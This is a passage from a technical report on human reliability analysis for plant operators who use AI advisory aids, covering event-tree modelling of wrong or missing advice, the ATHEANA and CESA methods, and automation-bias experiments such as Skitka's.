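- Aid advises closing quench valve AND operator leaves valve open AND does not start pump AND quench fails
- Aid advises closing quench valve AND operator closes it AND does not start pump

The last line contains no equipment failure at all, because the operator has already disabled the quench.

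If analysts build separate fault trees for "standby pump" and "automatic quench", the aid appears in both. A program that treats the aid states as independent events may then produce a cut set in which the aid is silent (so the pump stays off) and also advises closing the valve (so the quench is lost). Those two states cannot both occur in one demand. The analyst must delete such combinations or, more simply, keep the aid state as a heading in the event tree, so that each path contains exactly one state.

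### Recent proposals for AI aids

*Human Reliability Analysis*, another page of Hildebrandt's notes, proposes three new human failure events for operators with AI advice: following incorrect AI, overriding correct AI, and failing to detect a hallucination, meaning the operator accepts invented information as fact. Hildebrandt describes all the probabilities in the notes as illustrative, but the events can be checked against the partition.

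"Following incorrect AI" fits the state where the aid is wrong. It covers both the operator who closes the quench valve on bad advice and the one who accepts a false "no action needed". "Overriding correct AI" fits the state where the aid is correct, but less completely, because Hildebrandt defines it as rejecting the advice through distrust or misunderstanding. His page on automation bias also describes operators who stop reading an aid because its output is so often generic. An operator who never reads a correct recommendation has not rejected it, but the pump still stays off.

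Failing to detect a hallucination overlaps with following incorrect AI advice. Suppose the aid invents a leak in the quench line, and the operator believes it and closes the valve. Both descriptions apply to that one act. If this happens in 30 of every 100 such false reports, and the analyst enters both events at 0.3 and adds them, the model's estimate of how often the quench is lost will be twice the true value. If the operator believes an invented detail but no plant function is lost, there is no human failure event to count. It seems better to treat the undetected hallucination as a reason the operator followed wrong advice, and to use it in estimating that event's probability.

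The list omits silence, even though Hildebrandt's own account of automation bias begins with operators who miss what the aid did not flag. *Report 5*, a summary in the same notes, proposes new event-tree branches for whether the AI recommendation is correct and whether the operator follows or overrides it. The order is right, but both branches apply only when there is a recommendation. An analyst can replace the question about correctness with the five aid states and keep the rest of the proposal.

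Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, models a different arrangement, in which "AI" means a plant's control, alarm and shutdown systems and the human steps in when they fail. One of the two models treats each safeguard as a layer and multiplies the failure probabilities: 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for the operator's response to alarms, 0.01 for the automatic safety system and 0.01 for manual shutdown. The result is 1 in 10 million. The other model, a network of linked causes with different inputs, gives a result 76 to 1,100 times as high.

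Multiplying the layer probabilities works if each failure removes only its own layer. An advisory aid breaks that condition because wrong advice can lead the operator to disable later layers. Suppose an aid joins Wen's plant and gives harmful advice in one control failure out of 100, operators follow it half the time, and following it defeats both the safety system and the manual shutdown. That path has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 5 in 100,000, which is 500 times the figure for the four layers together. The numbers for the aid are invented, but changing the layer probabilities could not add this path, because the layer model has no branch on which the operator takes a wrong action.

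## Choosing which wrong advice gets its own failure event

An AI aid could give an operator many different false or harmful messages during a cooling failure, but a risk model can include only a few of them as separate events. The analyst therefore needs a way to find the messages that matter and a reason for leaving out the rest. Reliability analysts faced the same problem with harmful operator actions long before AI aids existed, and most left those actions out of their models.

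### Why risk models left harmful actions out

In most nuclear risk models, when an accident calls for an operator's response, the operator either carries out the required action or does not. As He and colleagues explain, many models include harmful acts from before the accident, such as leaving equipment misaligned after a test, and mistakes that start an accident. But they leave out harmful actions that an operator takes once the accident is under way.

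An analyst can list the required actions from the procedures, but nobody writes a list of the wrong ones, and in principle an operator could use almost any control at any moment. To narrow the possibilities, the analyst has to work out why someone would do the wrong thing. Harmful actions also complicate the model, because they can remove a system on which later branches depend, and their probabilities are hard to estimate. Dang and Reer (2002), in *Decision and commission errors*, saw promising progress in finding such errors but thought that, while quantification remained a problem, analysts could only partly determine how much risk the errors add.

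Some established methods cover wrong actions only partly. THERP, the 1983 handbook method, gives probabilities for picking the wrong switch from a row, but analysts typically do not model what that error then does to the plant. The ASME standard has no specific requirement on the subject. The NRC's 2005 guide recommends that future models include harmful actions and that analysts at least search for conditions that make them likely. Britain's nuclear regulator goes further and expects plants to identify credible misdiagnoses and model the failures that follow.

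Practice varies just as much. In a 2017 survey by He and colleagues, 17 nuclear plants and technical organisations answered a question about harmful post-accident actions. Four modelled the actions together with their effects on the plant. Seven allowed for the actions in their error probabilities, possibly without modelling the effects, and six left them out.

By then, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had offered a test of which harmful actions matter most. Its 2000 report, by experts from 13 countries, singled out actions in which the operator fails to perform one function and also disables other equipment needed to control the accident, or otherwise makes the accident worse. Closing the quench valve and leaving the standby pump off meets that description, but accepting a false "no action needed" does not, because only the pump is lost.

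He et al. give another reason to focus on mistaken decisions. Someone who presses the wrong button by accident still has the right intention and can correct the slip. Wrong advice causes people to misunderstand the situation, which makes them less likely to recover.

### ATHEANA: from the accident to the misleading context

Two methods, ATHEANA and CESA, offer a structured search, and they work in opposite directions. ATHEANA analysts begin with an accident, identify the functions it requires and ask which actions could defeat them. They then look for circumstances in which such an action would seem right. NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) divides the work into nine steps, which would look like this for the cooling example:

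1. Define the question, such as whether the aid makes overheating more likely.
2. Set the scope, including which initiating events to cover.
3. Describe the accident as the risk model assumes it will unfold: flow falls, alarms sound and the instruments read correctly.
4. Define the human failure event and the unsafe action behind it, in this case closing the quench valve.
5. Gather information on training, procedures, displays and habits that could make the crew vulnerable.
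6. Search for plausible departures from the assumed accident that could mislead the crew, and discard those not worth further work.
7. Consider whether the crew would notice the error and recover.
8. Ask experts to estimate the probability.
9. Put the event and its probability into the risk model.

Step 6, the central step of the method, is to look for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and influences on the crew that makes an unsafe action more likely. For the quench valve, this could be a pressure sensor on the quench line that drifts in a week when the crew has already repaired a real leak. *ATHEANA*, another page in Hildebrandt's notes, treats AI advisory systems as a new category of such contexts.

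In one of the ATHEANA analyses that Reer reviews, searching for variants of an accident raised the estimated probability of an unsafe action tenfold. The action is stopping safety injection, which replaces lost cooling water, after a small leak. The analysts started with a broken pipe or vessel. They assumed that one break in ten occurs where it misleads the crew, and that a misled crew makes the error one time in ten, for a total of 0.01. They then found a variant in which a safety valve sticks open. They assumed that this leak always misleads the crew, which raised the total to 0.1 even though they kept the misled crew's error probability at one in ten. An aid could behave similarly if it confused a slow fall in cooling flow with a quench leak far more often than it did a sudden fall.

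The method can also lead analysts to overlook other contexts in which operators make the same error. Reer gives the example of an accident in which a reactor loses its main feedwater. The ATHEANA analysts considered only one context in which operators would cut back the remaining cooling, and gave that context a probability of one in 10 million. This implies that operators almost never make the error in any other context. Reer finds this difficult to defend, because operators at the Trojan and Davis-Besse plants degraded this kind of cooling while their level instruments were available. An analyst who treats the aid's advice as the only possible reason for closing the quench valve would repeat the mistake.

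ATHEANA takes a lot of work. The guidance on finding misleading contexts is about 70 pages long, and the analysis of the two American errors described here takes up dozens more. According to another review, which Reer cites, analysts will probably use the full process for only a few events.

### CESA: from the action to the wrong occasion

CESA analysts start with actions that are correct in some situation and look for other situations in which the same action would do harm. The method has four steps:

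1. List the operator actions that the plant's procedures require.
2. Pick out those that could disable an important system.
3. Find specific accidents in which such an action could wrongly appear to be required.
4. Describe these cases in detail and estimate their probabilities.

In the cooling example, a procedure for quench-line leaks would tell the operator to close the quench valve, so that action enters the list at step 1. It stays on it at step 2 because the quench is important, and becomes a case at step 3 when a leak alarm, real or false, coincides with a cooling failure.

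Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004), in *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, applied the method to a Swiss nuclear plant and made preliminary estimates for four of the cases they found. Reer's 2008 review gives the numbers:

| Harmful action | Accident | Main influences | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop safety injection | Loss of coolant | Stress | 0.000064 |
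| Cut back or stop feedwater and block its restart | Degraded cooling of equipment, with a backup feedwater system failing late | Misleading readings, habitual response | 0.00062 |
| Shut off cooling water to the reactor coolant pumps | Loss of AC power | Stress | 0.0011 |
| Start a reactor coolant pump | Degraded cooling of the pump | Misleading procedure, competing goal | 0.012 |

The last action is almost 190 times as likely as the first. Starting the pump has a sensible purpose, to prevent a steam bubble, and the emergency procedure could mislead the crew. The estimates are rough because they rest on THERP figures, which Reer doubts are suitable for decision errors.

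A later Swiss study, *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor* (Podofillini, Dang and colleagues, 2013), used CESA to find harmful actions and ATHEANA's expert judgement to estimate their probabilities, with input from interviews with plant staff. The most important harmful actions contributed about as much risk as the most important failures to act. The study covers one plant and relies on expert judgement, but it suggests that a model without harmful actions can omit a large share of the risk.

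CESA can also miss some errors. Reer warns analysts to pay attention to familiar actions that appear in no procedure and to errors that defeat functions operators start by hand. Operators start the standby pump by hand, so a search that covered only automatic systems would miss the false "no action needed" advice.

### Searching for an aid's wrong advice

For an aid, it makes sense to start with the equipment, as Belgian respondents to the survey by He and colleagues suggested. After cooling flow falls, three things still protect the vessel: the remaining flow from the running pump, the standby pump and the automatic quench. The operator can defeat these protections by stopping the running pump, leaving the standby pump off, closing the quench valve or bypassing the signal that triggers the quench.

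The next task is to find the message that would make each of these seem right. A reported bearing fault would justify stopping the running pump, a reported leak would justify closing the quench valve, and a reported temperature sensor fault would justify bypassing the trigger. A report that all is well would justify leaving the standby pump off. It helps to concentrate on the points where the operator has to make a decision. According to He and colleagues, researchers for the British nuclear operator EDF Energy proposed that the more complex harmful errors can occur only at these points.

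The aid may be unable to produce some of these messages. If it chooses its recommendations from a fixed list taken from the plant's procedures, that list serves as CESA's catalogue, and the analyst can strike out any action not on it. For the remaining actions, engineers can replay recorded alarms, distort one sensor at a time and count how often each wrong recommendation appears.

The analyst also notes which other indications contradict the message. A contradiction is a poor reason to drop the message, since the students in Skitka's study followed most wrong directives even though they had reliable gauges. A contradicting alarm probably protects the operator better than a reading that someone has to look up. A gauge that shares a faulty sensor with the aid will not contradict it.

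Finally, the analyst screens what is left by probability and consequence together. A simple way is to assume the worst about the operator, who always follows the advice and never starts the standby pump. This gives a ceiling on the risk from each message:

$$\text{ceiling} = P(\text{advice} \mid \text{flow falls}) \times P(\text{vessel overheats} \mid \text{advice followed, standby pump off})$$

The second factor is 0.01 if the quench is still in service, because the quench fails one time in 100, and 1 if the advice has disabled it. The advice rates below are invented.

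| Wrong advice | What contradicts it | Rate per cooling failure | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No action needed" | Low flow reading | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Stop the running pump | Normal vibration reading | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Bypass the quench trigger | Second temperature sensor | 0 (not on the aid's list) | 0 |
| Close the quench valve | Normal quench-line pressure | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The analyst can compare each message's ceiling with the risk of overheating without the aid. If operators without the aid fail to start the pump three times in 100, as Skitka's unaided students missed 3% of events, the vessel overheats in 0.0003 of cooling failures. The analyst might drop any message whose ceiling is below a tenth of that, or 0.00003, which would remove the messages about stopping the running pump and bypassing the trigger. The analyst should keep a running total of the dropped ceilings, because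 three messages with ceilings of 0.00001 would together reach the cut-off.

Closing the quench valve is the only advice to act that stays on the list. Its ceiling is 33 times the whole risk without the aid, and it would stay even if the aid gave this advice in only one of every 10,000 cooling failures. The false "no action needed" also stays, as advice not to act. He and colleagues suggest that harmful actions may require new events and a changed model structure, and closing the valve requires both.

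Only the remaining cases need a more realistic estimate of how often operators comply. Reer also reviews a method from the German reactor safety organisation GRS that offers first-pass values. These range from 0.01, when conditions are favourable and recovery is possible, through 0.1 and 0.5 to 1, when conditions are mainly adverse and recovery is impossible. At 0.5, the valve advice would still carry a risk of 0.005, about 17 times the unaided figure. The scale also includes zero, for conditions that cannot harm a decision, but zero should not apply here because wrong advice is itself an adverse condition.

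### Aids that write free text

An aid built on a language model may have no fixed list of recommendations. It could advise bypassing the quench trigger or propose an action that isn't in any procedure. It could also give the same bad advice in thousands of wordings, so the analyst cannot list its wrong outputs in advance.

One answer is to group the outputs by the protections they would defeat. "Close the quench valve", "isolate the quench line" and a long explanation of an invented leak all belong to one group, because an operator who believed any of them would disable the quench. The three protections in the example give seven groups, one for each possible combination of losses. Ten protections would give 1,023, which is too many to study, so an analyst would start with single protections and the combinations that one wrong diagnosis could lead an operator to disable.

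This keeps the list of events finite if the list of functions is complete. But an improvised action might harm something the analyst never thought to include, such as the cooling of a neighbouring vessel that shares the same water. MERMOS, a French method that Reer reviews, adds a residual probability of 0.00003 to 0.0003 for failures that nobody imagined. An analyst could add a similar "other" group for free text, though Reer notes that such a figure is easy to postulate but hard to justify. The MERMOS range also comes from expert judgement based on an older method for estimating human error, so it is weak evidence about text generators.

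Grouping helps less with estimating the probabilities. With a fixed list, engineers can search for the faults that trigger each recommendation. With free text, they have to sample outputs and count how many fall into each group. If *n* independent trials produce no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To get this upper limit below 0.00003 for advice that disables the quench, engineers would need about 100,000 simulated cooling failures with no such message. For advice that only leaves the pump off, about 1,000 would be enough, because the quench still works and a higher limit is acceptable. These estimates hold only if the simulated failures resemble real ones, and a software update could make the results obsolete.

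Someone also has to sort the outputs, and many will be ambiguous. The advice "Check the quench line and isolate it if the pressure keeps dropping" could be sound or disastrous, depending on what the pressure gauge shows next. A workable rule is to classify each message by the state the plant would reach if the operator followed it fully under that trial's conditions.

Operators may also respond differently to messages in the same group. For example, they may question a bare instruction to close the valve but not a fluent account that cites a pressure reading. A single probability for the group averages these responses, weighted by how often the aid writes each kind of message. Podofillini and Dang note that inappropriate decisions often result from very specific combinations of factors, so this average could hide the few messages that do most of the harm.

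A designer can make the problem smaller by letting the aid explain itself in free text but choose its recommended action from a fixed list. The analyst can then check the list as before. The explanation could still mislead an operator into closing the valve when the aid has not recommended it, so the analyst would still have to sample explanations, but only to estimate how often they give the operator a reason to disable something that the recommendation does not mention.

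## Stating what each failure probability is conditioned on

Each event that survives the screening now needs a probability, together with a written record of the conditions under which that probability holds.

### The two probabilities

In the cooling example, the omission event sits on the branch where the aid is silent. Its probability is

$$p_{\text{om}} = P(\text{operator does not start pump in time} \mid \text{flow falls, aid silent}, c)$$

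The commission event sits on the branch where the aid gives the wrong advice:

$$p_{\text{com}} = P(\text{operator closes quench valve} \mid \text{flow falls, aid advises closing it}, c)$$

*c* stands for everything else the analyst has recorded about the situation, such as how busy the operator is. There is a separate probability that the operator leaves the pump off given a false "no action needed" report.

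Neither probability includes the aid's failure rate, which belongs under the preceding heading in the event tree. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, but those misses were 2.4% of all 100 events. If the analyst enters 2.4% on the branch where the aid is silent, the model counts the aid's failure rate twice and understates the probability of a missed event by a factor of about 17.

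Some conditions change from one demand to the next, so the analyst has to average over them. Suppose the operator is busy with another job in 20% of the demands on which the aid is silent, and misses the fall in flow 60% of the time when busy and 30% when not. The probability for the branch is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.36. The 20% has to describe only the silent cases. If plant start-ups both make the aid more likely to miss events and keep the operator busy, the operator will be busy in a larger share of the silent cases than of all demands. The silent cases may also be harder than average, since an aid may miss mainly the events that people also find hard to notice.

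### Conditions to record

Reliability analysts already sort error data by the circumstances that affect people's performance. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft for the NRC by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, uses 20 such factors, including the reliability of information, multitasking, time pressure and training. For an operator with an aid, five conditions seem most worth stating.

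One condition to state is what evidence, if any, contradicts the aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats contradicting evidence as part of the definition of the bias. An operator who follows a wrong instruction when no available evidence contradicts it has made an error but is not biased. The paper also separates weak bias, in which the operator never consults the contradicting evidence, from strong bias, in which the operator knows of it and follows the aid anyway. The event tree needs a probability for all of these cases because the plant loses its quench in each. If nothing contradicts the aid, the probability that the operator follows the wrong instruction may be close to 1.

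The record should therefore name the contradicting indication and where the operator would find it, because the effort required matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion marked as coming from AI when the correction took extra work.

Xing and colleagues split a human error probability into one part for failures of thinking or attention and another for cases where the task takes longer than the time available. Suppose the quench trips at minute 12 and the time needed to start the pump is normally distributed, with a mean of 4 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 minute. An operator who notices the fall at minute 6 runs out of time in about 2% of cases, and one who notices at minute 7 in about 16%. These times are invented, but a silent aid could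 plausibly delay an operator by a minute.

It is less clear that being rushed makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not change how often participants gave up a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion, though it did seem to pull their answers closer to the wrong AI output. An analyst who raises the probability for time pressure should say whether the reason is having less time or a change in the operator's judgement.

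The next condition is workload, because a busy operator has less attention for the panel. A quiet shift does not remove the problem, though. Jovchevski and colleagues note that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer. Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may fall outside automation bias. Not calling them automation bias may be fair to the operator, but the analyst still has to count them because the tree covers failures from any cause.

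The aid's past reliability shapes how much operators check. The record should give the aid's actual failure rate and, if possible, the rate operators believe it has, since the two can differ. The aid in Skitka's study announced 94 of every 100 events, but students who used it guessed that it announced about 81. They still missed many of the events it did not announce.

The analyst should record what the plant told operators about the aid, without assuming that they will act on it. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which pilots were told beforehand that they could check five other indications of an engine fire. When the alerting system announced a false fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.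 Warnings may also reduce one type of error and not the other. In a later experiment by Skitka, training about both types reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

For the cooling example, the record might look like this:

| Condition | Aid silent, operator leaves pump off | Aid advises closing quench valve, operator closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting indication | Low flow reading on the panel, no separate alarm | Normal quench-line pressure, one screen away |
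| Time | Operator can start the pump until minute 12 | Operator can reopen the valve until minute 12 |
| Workload | One operator, also supervising a delivery | One operator, also supervising a delivery |
| Aid's past record | No known miss in two years | Two false leak reports in the past year |
| Plant's instructions | "The aid may miss events" | "Check the pressure before closing the valve" |

The two columns describe the same plant and aid but differ in every row except workload. If the software supplier later fixes the false leak reports, a reviewer can see that the right-hand probability needs reassessing, because operators may follow the next false report more readily after a long spell of good advice.

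### Skitka's experiment in numbers

The 41% and 65% rates used so far come from one 1990s experiment in which the aid followed a script. The experimenters decided in advance which events it would announce, which it would miss and when it would give a wrong directive. It ran on an early-1990s type of personal computer and could not explain its advice or answer questions. The experiment remains useful because it measured both kinds of error and included people who worked without the aid.

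Skitka recruited 80 undergraduates and gave half of them the aid. After two five-minute practice runs, each student worked alone through eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds. Steering with the joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press a button to report the position at 22 map markers and respond when gauges drifted into a red zone, which happened 56 times with one gauge and 22 times with three gauges together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not the student had responded, so a short lapse was enough to miss the event. The six unannounced events included two of each type, and the order of events varied between students.

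| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Total correct, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

These averages are less precise than they look. An average of 0.18 misses per student among 40 students is about seven misses in 240 opportunities, so the true unaided rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The commission rate is better established, at roughly 56% to 75%, but individual students differed widely. Of 39 students, nine followed all six wrong directives, another nine followed five, and one followed none.

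Students with the aid steered no better than the others and found the task just as hard, so the aid does not seem to have freed much attention. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for monitoring tended to follow more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). Those who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong tended to follow fewer (−0.44). Skitka's summary contradicts this second correlation by stating that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The correlation does not establish that distrust protects people, because students who check the gauges will both reject more wrong directives and notice more of them, which would raise their estimates.

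### Checking the totals

The total for students with the aid is the sum of three parts. They answered 83.03 ordinary events correctly, noticed 6 − 2.44 = 3.56 of the unannounced events and resisted 6 − 3.92 = 2.08 of the wrong directives:

$$83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08 = 88.67$$

For the unaided students, the same calculation adds the 71.85 ordinary events they answered correctly to the 5.82 they noticed of the six that the aid did not announce to the other group, which makes 77.67. Their total is 83.68, so the remaining 6.01 must come from the six occasions on which the other group received a wrong directive.

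The likely explanation is that no real event occurred on those occasions. In the later experiment, Skitka's example of a wrong directive is a report that a gauge is in the red zone when it is not. An unaided student had no reason to press anything, and doing nothing counted as correct. Had these been real events, the unaided students would probably have got about five of the six right, as they did with ordinary events. This is an inference from rounded averages, and the rounding would also explain the extra 0.01.

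The inference raises the aid's apparent advantage from 5 percentage points on all 100 occasions to 9.5 points on the 94 real events left after excluding the six wrong directives. On those 94, students with the aid were right on 86.59 (92.1%) and unaided students on 77.67 (82.6%). Both comparisons are valid. The 5-point figure includes the harm done by false advice when nothing was wrong. In a risk model, that harm belongs with the initiating events and the errors that disable equipment beforehand. The 9.5-point figure is closer to the value to use in the tree after a real demand.

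One of the report's percentages doesn't match its data. In the discussion of results, Skitka says students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events, but the counts give 3.56 out of 6, or 59%. Students followed wrong directives 65% of the time, so that figure was probably put in the wrong sentence by mistake. Aviation Today's account of the version that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in a journal in 1999 supports the counts. It reports that students missed 41% of the unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and followed 65% of the wrong directives. An analyst who relied on the mistaken accuracy figure would have entered an omission probability of 35% instead of 41%.

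### Total probability and excess over the baseline

The same result can be reported as a total or an excess probability. The total probability of missing an event when the aid was silent was 0.41. Subtracting the unaided baseline of 0.03 gives an excess of 0.38.

The event tree needs the total probability that an operator misses the event when the aid is silent. On that branch, the standby pump stays off and the vessel heats up just as fast whether the operator was relying on the aid or would have overlooked the reading anyway. An analyst who enters only the excess over the unaided miss rate leaves out the second case. With Skitka's figures the error is small, but with a harder task it could be large. If unaided operators miss a slow fall in flow 50% of the time and operators with a silent aid miss it 60% of the time, the excess is 0.1, and a tree that used it would understate the failure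 probability by a factor of six.

The opposite mistake is to enter the total and keep the plant's old event, "operator fails to start standby pump", on the same path. The old event already includes the unaided misses, so the model counts them twice.

Excess is the right quantity for a different question, namely what changes when the plant installs the aid. The change in the failure probability per demand is a sum over the aid states *s*:

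$$\Delta P = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{demand}) \times \left[P(\text{fail} \mid \text{demand}, s) - P_0(s)\right]$$

Here *P₀(s)* is the unaided baseline on the cases where the aid would be in state *s*. In Skitka's task, correct messages prevented about 11.9 failures per 100 real events and the aid's silence added about 2.4, which gives the net gain of 9.5 points found above. The calculation mixes two scoring rules, because pressing a wrong button counted as a failure on the ordinary events but not on the unannounced ones.

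Many experiments with AI report a switching rate, which is how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. This is a form of excess because it leaves out people who were wrong from the start. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured automation bias this way and found it in about 7% of cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) uses a similar definition, but its subjects are AI agents that receive false results from their tools, so its rates do not describe human operators.

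To convert a switching rate to a total, the analyst adds back the people who were already wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{wrong advice}) = P(\text{wrong before, still wrong}) + P(\text{right before, then wrong})$$

If 20 of 100 people would have made the mistake unprompted and another 7 switch to it, the total error probability is 0.27, almost four times the switching rate of 0.07. The switching rate also depends on which cases are counted. If an aid is wrong in one case out of five, switching to its wrong advice in 7% of all cases means switching in 35% of the cases where the advice is wrong.

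### Whether commission errors have a baseline

Skitka compared omission errors between the two groups but not commission errors, on the grounds that commission errors are "only logically possible" when there is an aid. This follows from defining a commission error as following an aid's wrong directive. But an operator can take the same harmful action, such as closing a quench valve, without advice, and the analyst needs the probability of that unaided action as a baseline.

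An older simulator study of airline crews, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), has such a baseline. Crews dealt with an engine shutdown using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe the result, the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% of pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The total probability of error after wrong advice is therefore 0.75, and the excess over the baseline is 0.5.

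The percentages probably come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what may be the same simulation, with twelve airline crews and three types of checklist. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, the other marked items complete automatically, and a paper checklist served as the control. If the crews were split evenly, 75% and 25% would mean three of four crews and one of four. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the checklists made no difference. The study is good evidence that crews can make this error without automated advice, but weak evidence about how much the advice adds.

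The baseline also depends on how people work without an aid. Mosier and colleagues compared crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist, and concluded that relying on memory also discourages people from gathering information. A plant that measures its unaided baseline should therefore have operators follow the procedure as they would in a real outage of the aid.

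Judging by the totals above, Skitka's task also had a baseline, but it was close to zero because nothing on the gauges or the map gave an unaided student a reason to press a button. Pilots with an engine fire, by contrast, have to shut down one engine and could pick the wrong one. The baseline depends on how tempting the wrong action is without any advice.

This affects the branches that the analyst pruned from the cooling tree. Suppose the pressure sensor on the quench line has drifted, so the panel itself suggests a leak. If operators then close the valve 10% of the time without advice and 50% of the time when the aid recommends it, the wrong-action probability is 0.5 on the wrong-advice branch. The branches where the aid is silent or visibly unavailable also need a wrong-action path, with a probability of about 0.1. The analyst can safely prune those paths only if operators rarely close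 the valve without advice.

False reassurance has the most obvious baseline, because an operator who accepts "no action needed" leaves the standby pump off, just as an unaided operator does when nobody notices the reading. The analyst should use the total here too, and can take the unaided figure from the plant's existing model.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

It matters whether an aid fails by giving wrong advice or by giving none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens and colleagues (2015) tested both failures in a simulated process plant, which is closer to the cooling example than a flight simulator is. Participants diagnosed faults with an aid that was right for several trials and then failed once without warning. The aid gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another, while a control group worked without an aid throughout.

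When the aid was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Both failures undid some of these benefits, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Missing advice slowed participants and reduced their accuracy only modestly.

The terms "missing advice" and "automation gone" leave the aid state unclear, since the screen could have shown a fault or been blank. The condition seems closer to "visibly unavailable" than to "silent", because people can notice when an aid that has named the fault on every trial stops doing so, and can then start working on the problem themselves. The longer times and modest loss of accuracy fit this reading.

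This result is therefore not evidence that silence is nearly harmless. In Skitka's task, the students had to notice events themselves, and a silent aid gave them no reason to look. A participant who already knows there is a fault to diagnose has passed the step where a silent aid causes errors.

The result also depends on the aid's history. Earlier comparisons had been hard to interpret because participants expected one kind of error more than the other. Wickens and colleagues avoided this by testing the first failure after the aid had performed perfectly for a while. Operators at a plant whose aid has never failed are in much the same position, but operators who have seen two false leak reports this year may treat a third with more suspicion.

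### Evidence from AI aids

A modern counterpart to Skitka's experiment would need an AI aid that sometimes misses events and sometimes gives wrong advice, and an unaided group working on the same cases. Recent studies with AI aids tend to include only some of these elements.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes close. It compares people at the United States Military Academy with members of the general public and includes a control condition without advice. Respondents made an identification, then received advice and could change their answer. Following incorrect advice counted as automation bias. Respondents in the control condition made only their first identification and then moved on, so the study could not measure omissions, in which someone misses something because an aid gave no advice. Making a judgement before seeing the advice may also help people resist it, whereas an operator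 in a control room often sees the alarm and the aid's diagnosis together.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025) measured commission errors by recording accuracy before and after participants saw the AI's feedback, so each person served as their own unaided baseline. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. The falls show only the increase in errors over the baseline, so an analyst would have to add the errors people made before the feedback to get a total for the tree.

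*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) gives figures closer to total failure probabilities. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, so the probability of a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice was 0.6. The difference of 22.5 percentage points is between correct and wrong advice, not between wrong advice and unaided work, so it would overstate the effect of wrong advice if correct advice also improves on unaided work.

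The same caution applies to a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. For the most experienced readers, the rates were 45.5% and 82.3%.

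These correspond to error probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.55 after wrong advice, compared with 0.65 for Skitka's students. Experienced professionals did better, but not by enough for a plant to assume its operators would reject bad advice. The study included no unaided readings and used simulated suggestions, so it measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

For omission events, a plant with an AI aid will probably have to collect its own data. Measuring a rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 silent demands. Those demands have to be rare, or the operators will learn to expect them. If the aid announces 94 of every 100 demands, as Skitka's did, the operators with the aid need about 1,700 simulated demands. A group without the aid also needs enough of the same silent cases. Few plants can run that many demands in a full control-room simulator.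 Plants could instead use shorter exercises on a desktop copy of the panel, if the exercises keep the other work that competes for the operator's attention.

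## Accounting for shared causes, repeated errors and second checkers

A risk program multiplies the probabilities of separate events unless the analyst links them. This assumes that one failure never makes another more likely, which can be wrong when a case is hard for both the aid and the operator, when the same operator keeps trusting an aid that keeps being wrong, or when the colleague who checks a decision has read the same wrong message.

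### Cases that are hard for both the aid and the operator

If the cooling flow falls so slowly that the readings look normal for several minutes, the aid may miss the fall because it resembles noise. An operator watching the panel may miss it for the same reason, even without looking at the aid.

Let *m(x)* be the probability that the aid misses a case of type *x*, and *h(x)* the probability that an operator working without the aid misses it. If the two judge each case separately, both miss a case of type *x* with probability *m(x)h(x)*. The analyst needs the average of this product over all the cases that arise, written E[*mh*]. Covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

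$$\text{Cov}(m,h) = E[mh] - E[m]\,E[h]$$

Since E[*mh*] is the probability that both miss, rearranging gives:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[m]\,E[h] + \text{Cov}(m,h)$$

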